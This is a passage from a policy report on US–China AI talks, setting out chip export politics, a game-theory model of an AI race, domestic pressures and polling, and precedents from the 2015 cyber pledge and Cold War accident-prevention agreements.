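However, the administration had put off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the move, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Trump later suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. The two governments kept chips out of the text, but Washington may have held back on chip restrictions for months to maintain a good atmosphere. If so, it is impossible to tell how much of that restraint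 was for the sake of AI talks, since it also protected the trade truce.

### Shenzhen, three days after the rule

The November rule ended much of that restraint just before a summit. On November 17 China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi still called for cooperation on AI. On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. The next day Beijing extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export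 control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that Beijing's separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

China had acted similarly in October, when Washington told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue. So far Beijing has remained willing to talk while protesting about technology.

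China's patience may have another explanation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration and see Trump himself as their best hope of stopping more, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If so, China was still linking the issues but using friendliness to seek relief on chips. This would also give Washington some leverage, though it produced no new Chinese commitment on AI that Beijing has confirmed.

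The rule may also be one reason the promised November session of the AI Dialogue seems not to have taken place, though officials may simply have been busy with the summit.

The record supports keeping chip controls separate from AI risk when an agreement requires China to give up little, as with the incident channel. It provides less evidence about joint tests or limits on training, which would require China to give up more and might require concessions on chips, as in the worked example. H200s would probably not be enough, because Beijing already limits purchases of them. China would more likely want better chips or a promise of no further controls, and either would be a much larger concession for Washington.

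Chinese retaliation has not yet tested even the agreements that require little of either government. Beijing's pauses in its export controls on rare earths and other minerals expire in January, and Chinese companies that rent chips abroad could lose access to them in February. If China lets the pauses lapse but still sends officials to an AI session, that will be better evidence that the AI talks are separate from the export control dispute than a friendly meeting in Shenzhen.

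## The idea of an AI race and domestic politics

American chip controls rest partly on a belief that the two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI. The same belief limits what negotiators can offer, because an official who expects the winner to dominate the loser will not slow down without good evidence that the other side is too.

### When restraint pays

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers or let them race. The numbers are invented. A country that races alone gains 3 from its lead, and the other loses 5 by falling behind. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country that races also makes a shared disaster more likely, such as the loss of control of a powerful system. In the first table, this danger lowers each government's result by 1 for every country that races. Each cell gives the American result first, then the Chinese.

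| Small danger | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma model of the AI race, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 2 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −2 instead of −6 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back.

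In the second table, the danger costs each government 4 for every country that races, and nothing else has changed.

| Large danger | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −9 | −8, −8 |

Racing alone now has a payoff of −1, so each government prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other races, holding back is still slightly worse than racing too. This is an assurance game, in which the choice depends on trust. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If the harm from the danger were greater than 5, it should hold back whatever the other does.

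If officials believe the prize is large enough, racing can look like the better choice even when they also believe it is dangerous. In the second game, for example, raising the gain from leading alone from 3 to 10 would again make racing the better choice whatever the other side did. Confidence in winning is an even greater obstacle to an agreement. If American officials in the first game were sure they would win if both countries raced, they would expect 3 − 2 = 1 from racing, which is more than the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. No Chinese promise to slow down would then be worth accepting.

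An agreement needs inspection or penalties if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its promise. If the race is an assurance game, each side mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back. The incident channel works in both cases because it doesn't require either side to slow down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by cutting back on safety. It finds that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Exchanging test results might have that effect on American and Chinese developers, while exchanging safety methods probably would not.

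### What American leaders have said

Trump has said he believes the AI race offers a large prize and is confident of winning it. He told Fox News in May 2026 that guardrails are difficult between competitors and that "it does not really work that way too much". But he also said "we want to have some guardrails", according to the Geopolitechs transcript.

Bessent has been more categorical. On June 23 he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this above concerns about safety and job losses. In early September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng in New York, he said at a Breitbart event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S.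 To Win*, 2026).

Trump then rejected calls for new rules several times in one month. On September 13, a day after Amodei urged the industry to slow down, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted a need for some regulation but named no rules. The next day he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he had dinner with Amodei on September 27 and still argued afterwards that strict rules could let China overtake the United States. Two days later he promoted self-regulation at a White House lunch for technology executives.

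Between the Ireland trip and that lunch, Trump and Xi approved the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. Trump's belief in a race evidently doesn't prevent him from agreeing to talks and warnings, but it makes him much less likely to accept a limit on what American companies may build, which he has refused to impose even at home. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that because both governments value AI for global competition, it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

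### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's official plans give reason to doubt the assumption in both tables that the two countries want the same prize. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers factories, shops, schools, hospitals and government offices, and sets no target for superintelligence. Four months earlier, Xi had told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

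American technology companies are also spending more on AI than Chinese ones. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone, much of it on data centres for AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. He thinks the idea of a race came largely from the United States and could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders who hear that Washington is racing for permanent dominance have a reason to start racing themselves. In November 2024, for example, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,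 recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Critics said the commission offered hardly any evidence of a Chinese equivalent.

There are good arguments against the view that China is not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several Chinese companies say they want to build such systems. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition, much as Remler, the former State Department official, argued about the Geneva talks. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University also argue that China is pursuing AGI in ways that American observers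 overlook, including projects in Wuhan that build AI into industry and city management.

Some of the official evidence is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong* AI, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. A reader who expects a race will take it to mean AGI.

On balance, China's government has put spreading AI first, while some of its companies pursue more powerful systems with its approval. A promise not to build superintelligence would therefore be easier for Beijing to make than Washington tends to assume. But Washington would also learn less from it, since a country can easily give up something it wasn't trying to do. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap without any national race by following American methods closely.

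Countries can also compete by spreading the use of AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from adopting general-purpose technologies widely than from inventing them first. If that holds for AI, reaching the frontier first is less valuable than Trump and Bessent believe, and both countries would give up less by holding back there. Trump and Bessent would be right if a superintelligent system gave its owner an advantage that nobody could later overcome, but earlier technologies offer little evidence about whether it would.

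### Pressures in Washington

Members of the administration and Congress who distrust Beijing can make almost any concession politically difficult. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best American technology to a country that could copy it, according to Fudan University. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants "some guardrails" but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security, Superville and Tang reported. A negotiator could probably defend a warning line to these critics, but they would attack a limit on American training runs as a gift to China.

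Companies have used the same argument for purposes that have little to do with security. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American developers could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". That August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million, to oppose rules that they said would slow innovation and help China. Trump also hears regularly from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks. The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) linked their advice to his support for unrestricted development.

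But the industry is no longer united. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", ABC News reported. Sacks replied that the executives set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence, Superville and Tang reported.

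Sacks's reply is fair if each company would gain by stopping alone, as in the game with a danger above 5, but not if a company that stopped would only lose customers and staff to its rivals. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over its safety risks, applied this reasoning to countries and called for "mutual slowing" with China.

Amodei's more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

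A law of this kind would strengthen the position of American negotiators, who currently cannot promise much about companies whose cooperation is voluntary. It would also shrink the American lead if Chinese companies did not wait too. CAISI estimated in April that China's DeepSeek was about eight months behind, so a single 90-day wait would cut that gap by more than a third. Repeated waits could eliminate it, so even the plan's supporters have a reason to want China to adopt the same waits.

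Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

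The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI had decided few races but argued that strong legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Democratic committee chairs can act sooner by summoning officials to explain the AI Dialogue. Hearings could force Bessent to publish details of his understandings with China, but could also make him more cautious about offering concessions on chips.

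### What Americans tell pollsters

Most polls suggest that voters care less about the race than their leaders do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead, while 36% thought China was, although Trump and Bessent repeatedly say that the United States leads.

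In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important goal for government, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When a Fox News poll made registered voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 65% wanted compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its result is consistent with the other two polls.

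The wording of survey questions affects the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public appeared to treat winning the AI race as a top national priority. But people can want both U.S. leadership and careful development, and a survey shows which matters more to them only if they have to choose between the two.

Americans who support AI rules at home do not necessarily support a deal with Beijing. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in July 2026 that 57% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% preferred to limit its power (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). But 63% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, so his base is the group most likely to object to an agreement.

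That question was about China in general. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group linked to former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The question named the Party, which probably increased the distrust, and the poll predates the 2026 summits. Still, the result suggests voters would want a way to check compliance.

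Only 42% of 1,025 adults surveyed in March 2026 were following US–China relations at least somewhat closely, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). Trump therefore has considerable freedom to make a modest agreement, and any opposition would come mainly from Congress and his own supporters.

### Pressures in Beijing

Outsiders know much less about the politics of AI in Beijing, because Chinese officials settle most disagreements in private. Economic pressure is the easiest to see. The government set growth targets of around 5% for 2023, 2024 and 2025 while a property slump held back the economy, and it expects AI to raise productivity. Limits that slowed the use of AI in factories would therefore meet strong resistance, while limits on the most powerful experimental systems would threaten growth less, at least in the short term.

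Automation also creates a political danger for China's leaders. Official unemployment among urban Chinese aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. Leaders who worry about unrest have a reason to manage the spread of AI carefully, but they have not slowed it much so far and face little public demand to slow it. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

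Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a system that escaped its operators' control could also evade the Communist Party's censors. Party leaders therefore have a reason to want AI under human control besides the fear of catastrophe expressed in the November *Qiushi* essay. But their insistence on control also makes them unlikely to let foreigners examine how Chinese models work or what they have been trained not to say.

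Security agencies probably reinforce that reluctance. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Technical talks need these people, and if they can't travel, China will have to send officials who know less about the models or hold the sessions in China.

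Chinese companies and local governments push in the other direction. Companies want computing power, foreign customers and freedom to release their models, while provinces compete to attract these companies. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that Beijing has trouble restraining investment it has encouraged.

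Still, Xi can overrule a company much more easily than Trump can. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a large financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. If Xi agreed to delay a dangerous model, he could probably impose the delay within days and without a new law. Americans would find it hard to tell whether the company had complied, because China has no independent courts, opposition legislators or free press to expose a breach.

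## The 2015 Obama–Xi agreement on cyber theft

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement is the closest US–China precedent for a promise about AI, because it was a political commitment between two leaders about a fast-changing technology, and a government that broke it would normally do so in secret.

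### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, so it did not restrict ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers would have broken it by passing an American fighter jet manufacturer's price list to a Chinese competitor, but not by copying the jet's plans for their own air force. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial*, writes that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security and that neither explained how to distinguish it from commercial theft. The pledge therefore did not cover the recent theft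 of about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China.

Xi's spoken version was shorter. In the transcript in USC US-China Institute's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), his interpreter says neither government will engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning commercial intent. Taken literally, that would also have forbidden stealing the fighter plans, but neither government behaved as if it did.

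The presidents also agreed that each government would give timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, and a hotline would handle disputes over particular requests. The FBI, the American intelligence agencies and China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, were to take part. The September 2026 texts on AI contain no similar duty to answer or regular review.

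### Why Beijing agreed

The United States had spent more than two years increasing pressure on China over cyber theft before the agreement. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers for stealing from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with hacking of this kind. The officers were unlikely to stand trial. China responded to the indictment by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues.

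Sanctions were a more serious threat, because they could hurt the Chinese companies that profited from the theft. In April 2015, Obama gave himself the power to impose them. By late August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration was preparing to do so. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* says that Beijing then sent Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate. The agreement saved the visit, but Obama kept the sanctions in reserve and said the question now was whether words would be "followed by actions".

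Xi also had his own reasons to stop much of the hacking. Some military hackers seem to have worked for paying customers on the side. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the Shanghai unit to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. Xi was already purging corrupt generals and trying to end the army's private business deals, and at the end of 2015 he moved cyber operations into a new branch of the armed forces. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) that China kept the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. If Lewis is right, Xi already intended to do most of what he promised Obama.

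### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) contains the best public evidence on compliance. The company followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and May 2016, it found 262 cases of these groups breaking into a victim's network from outside, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations and from the equipment and monitoring it sold to customers.

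FireEye's monthly count of compromises peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the start of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review. By May 2016 it was below five, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). These figures seem to include every compromise still active in a given month, because 262 cases over 40 months would average fewer than seven a month if FireEye had counted each case only once. The count could therefore have fallen partly because defenders removed intruders sooner, even if hackers broke in just as often.

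FireEye was cautious about what caused the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The company called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that also included Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. It suspected that a further dip just before Xi's visit was meant to avoid embarrassing him.

Accounts of the data differ on how far the count had fallen by the time the presidents met. MIT Technology Review puts the count at 10 by then, while a FireEye account in The Cipher Brief describes a fall from more than 60 operations in 2013 to about two dozen at the time of the agreement, and then to a handful. By these figures, roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the fall came before the pledge.

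The fall was probably real. The heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) also reported less Chinese hacking in 2016. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. It laid off about 10% of its staff that summer, and its executives blamed the lack of Chinese attacks. Porter (2017) conceded in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that his company, FireEye, could have missed stealthier hackers or thefts from firms without outside security. But its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and he thought it almost impossible that theft on the old scale had gone unnoticed.

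But the hacking of companies did not stop. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. At one American technology company, hackers collected files on navigation software that could help either a commercial manufacturer or a missile programme. FireEye said it could not definitively classify such cases without knowing who used the data. Some hackers also found other targets. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

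### The accusations of 2018

American experts disagreed about whether China was still complying. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that intrusions serving Chinese industrial policy were continuing. Lewis replied in Inside Cybersecurity that "most people" thought the deal was holding. *Careful what you wish for*, published that April by CNAS, a Washington think tank, found little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement as written. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement might have encouraged China to use hackers whose links to the state it could deny.

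Assessments became more critical later that year. In September, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its promise to the United States and similar ones to Australia and Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, the South China Morning Post reported.

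In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to clients' systems in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security and violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges, and no court has ruled on them.

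Britain made the same accusation that day, The Jakarta Post (2018) reported. It could cite its own agreement with China, signed a month after Xi's visit to Washington and similar to the US one. The G20 had adopted almost the same sentence in November 2015. Burke thinks the G20 would probably not have done so without the US–China pledge. The wording thus became a standard that other governments could hold China to, though it did not stop the theft.

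### A lapsed promise or quieter spies

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the theft resumed. China may have kept its promise until Trump's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. Or it may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for a change it was already making, from easily detected army hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal promise to Obama that expired when Obama left office.

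At least one alleged theft predates the trade war, which casts doubt on the idea that the trade war caused the breach. In November 2017, months before the first tariffs, the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm. According to the indictment, they stole trade secrets from Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment, in January 2016, less than four months after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state of ordering the theft, though private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, conclude that commercial theft never came close to stopping. They attribute the apparent slowdown to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on freelance hackers.

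But concealment probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because FireEye was watching many companies and Joyce still called the fall dramatic while accusing China of breaking the agreement. The most likely explanation is that Xi's military clean-up caused most of the decline and the pledge added a little. Some theft continued throughout, carried out by more careful hackers. Worsening relations then left China with less reason to hold back, which would explain why officials saw more theft in 2018.

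### Four conditions for a pledge that works

Such a pledge is more likely to last if it clearly defines the forbidden act, each side can detect breaches, breaches carry a credible penalty, and both sides benefit. The 2015 agreement met some of these conditions better than others.

The agreement described the act of theft clearly enough, but it covered theft only when the motive was commercial. Porter writes that analysts argue far more about why hackers broke in than about which country sent them. Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed experts on the AI talks, expects a similar problem with AI because neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

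Detection went better than sceptics had predicted, because each theft had a victim with a reason to look for it and security companies that were paid to find it. Still, the two governments had no agreed way to decide whether a breach had occurred, so China could reject each accusation. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016) describes such a method as necessary.

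The threat of sanctions was credible in September 2015 but much less so afterwards. Goldsmith and Williams point out that by the end of 2018 Washington had threatened China with cyber sanctions for more than three years and had never imposed them for commercial theft. They cite a Washington Post report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked sanctions in December 2018 because he feared they would derail trade talks. Bessent, who leads on both trade and AI, would face the same choice between sanctions and trade talks if China broke a promise on AI. Washington also had no concession to withdraw if China broke the 2015 pledge, because by its own account it had never stolen secrets for American companies and so had given up nothing.

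Both sides benefited at first. The United States suffered less theft, while Xi got a successful visit and political cover for reforming the army. China benefited less once the visit was over, and less still after Trump imposed tariffs.

The table applies the same conditions to the AI promises.

| Condition | Incident channel | Misuse pledge | Statement on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined act | Not yet, without a list of reportable events | No, "misuse" is undefined | Partly for nuclear use; poorly for other military action |
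| Detection | Good if the incident harms the other country | Attacks are visible, but official negligence is hard to prove | Almost none |
| Penalty | Modest: the other side can withhold its own warnings | Sanctions are possible but costly to trade talks | None without proof of a breach |
| Mutual benefit | Yes | Strong for biological weapons, weaker for hacking | Strong for nuclear use, doubtful for drones |

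R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that an AI agreement would restrain only the party that honoured it, because a research programme that complies looks the same as one that breaks the agreement. This is a serious objection to limits on training, because such violations have no victim to report them. It applies less to the incident channel, because the victim of an intrusion might discover it without a warning, as in the Medicare example. China would not learn of an incident that stayed inside an American laboratory, but it would also have less need of a warning.

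The incident channel comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its main weakness, the lack of a list of reportable events, is the easiest to fix. Officials could also adopt the 2015 practice of reviewing each other's responses twice a year, but it would need some protection from politics. The cyber dialogue met as planned in December 2015 and June 2016, but the first Trump administration replaced it with a broader law enforcement dialogue that met only once, in October 2017.

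A misuse pledge would have the same problem with the word "knowingly" as the 2015 agreement. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. Either president could say the same about a criminal who downloads an open-weight model. Compliance with a duty to help investigate would be easier to judge, because the government that asked for help knows whether it received an answer. For example, the Justice Department asked China for help before charging the Boyusec employees and said it received "no meaningful response". The two governments also share a stronger interest in stopping criminals and terrorists than they had in the 2015 pledge, which mainly protected American companies. That interest does not extend to the state-backed hackers who already use AI.

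The statement on human control of nuclear weapons meets only the condition of mutual benefit, so that benefit alone would have to sustain it. Xi's interest in controlling the launch decision himself is likely to last much longer than his interest in restraining army hackers, which depended partly on a reform he could finish and a visit that soon ended.

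## US–Soviet agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war

Within three years of the 2015 cyber pledge, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile, yet several of their agreements to prevent accidental war are still in force. Proposals for AI often copy five of these agreements, signed between 1963 and 1988. None limited how many weapons either side could have.

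### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the White House and the Kremlin had no quick way to exchange messages. The Soviet ambassador recalled giving his telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. Each had to run the equipment on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The American end was in the Pentagon's command centre, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

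Operators tested the line every day, but leaders rarely used it. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* dates its first real use to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy in November 1963 and its next to the Six-Day War of June 1967. The two sides exchanged about 20 messages during that war. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft the US Navy had launched were only going to help the ship.

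Simon and Simon (2017) conclude in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy can't match its speed. In DW's *Ukraine war*, the historian Bernd Greiner says that leaders never used the hotline for urgent decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the surviving written messages from 1967.

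### The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971

The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 specified when each government had to send the other a message, which the hotline agreement had not done. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the Soviets had wanted joint action against attacks by other countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, while the Americans had mainly wanted notifications. The final text is closer to what the Americans wanted.

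The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The country that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless. Each government must also report unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect, and any interference with those systems. It must announce in advance any launch of a missile that will travel beyond its territory towards the other country. Urgent messages go over the hotline, so the agreement needed no staff of its own.

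The emergency duties apply only when an event "could create a risk" of nuclear war, so each government judges for itself whether it must report. Bessent's test of a "national security level" for AI incidents gives governments similar discretion. Unlike the AI texts, though, the 1971 agreement names the kinds of event it covers. No urgent notice under the agreement is publicly known, so there is little evidence on whether these duties helped.

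### Incidents at Sea, 1972

The Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy in the 1960s, and its crews began to challenge American ships around the world. Soviet captains pushed their ships against other ships' hulls, shone lights at their bridges to blind the crew and disrupted exercises. Alberque and colleagues acknowledge that Americans sometimes behaved similarly. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber making low passes near the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board.

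The United States had already proposed talks that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, after holding an exercise with more than 200 ships earlier that year. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that such large concentrations of ships made both sides fear that one collision could draw in nearby vessels. They also cite a Soviet interpreter who said privately that the admirals doubted whether some of their young captains could handle a ship well enough.

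Naval officers negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussions kept away from political attention.

Under the rules, a captain must keep clear of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling, and must not simulate an attack on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, though the text sets no minimum distance. Crews announce their intentions with standard signals, so they don't need a common language. Each side must also warn sailors and pilots in advance of any planned activity at sea that could endanger them.

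If one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through the naval attaché, the officer who represents the navy at the embassy. Officers from both navies also review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. Both navies remain free to build, deploy and spy as they like.

This procedure survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the USS Harlan County eight times while it observed an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim that the agreement had been broken, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow but declined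 the usual lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Did the rules reduce incidents?

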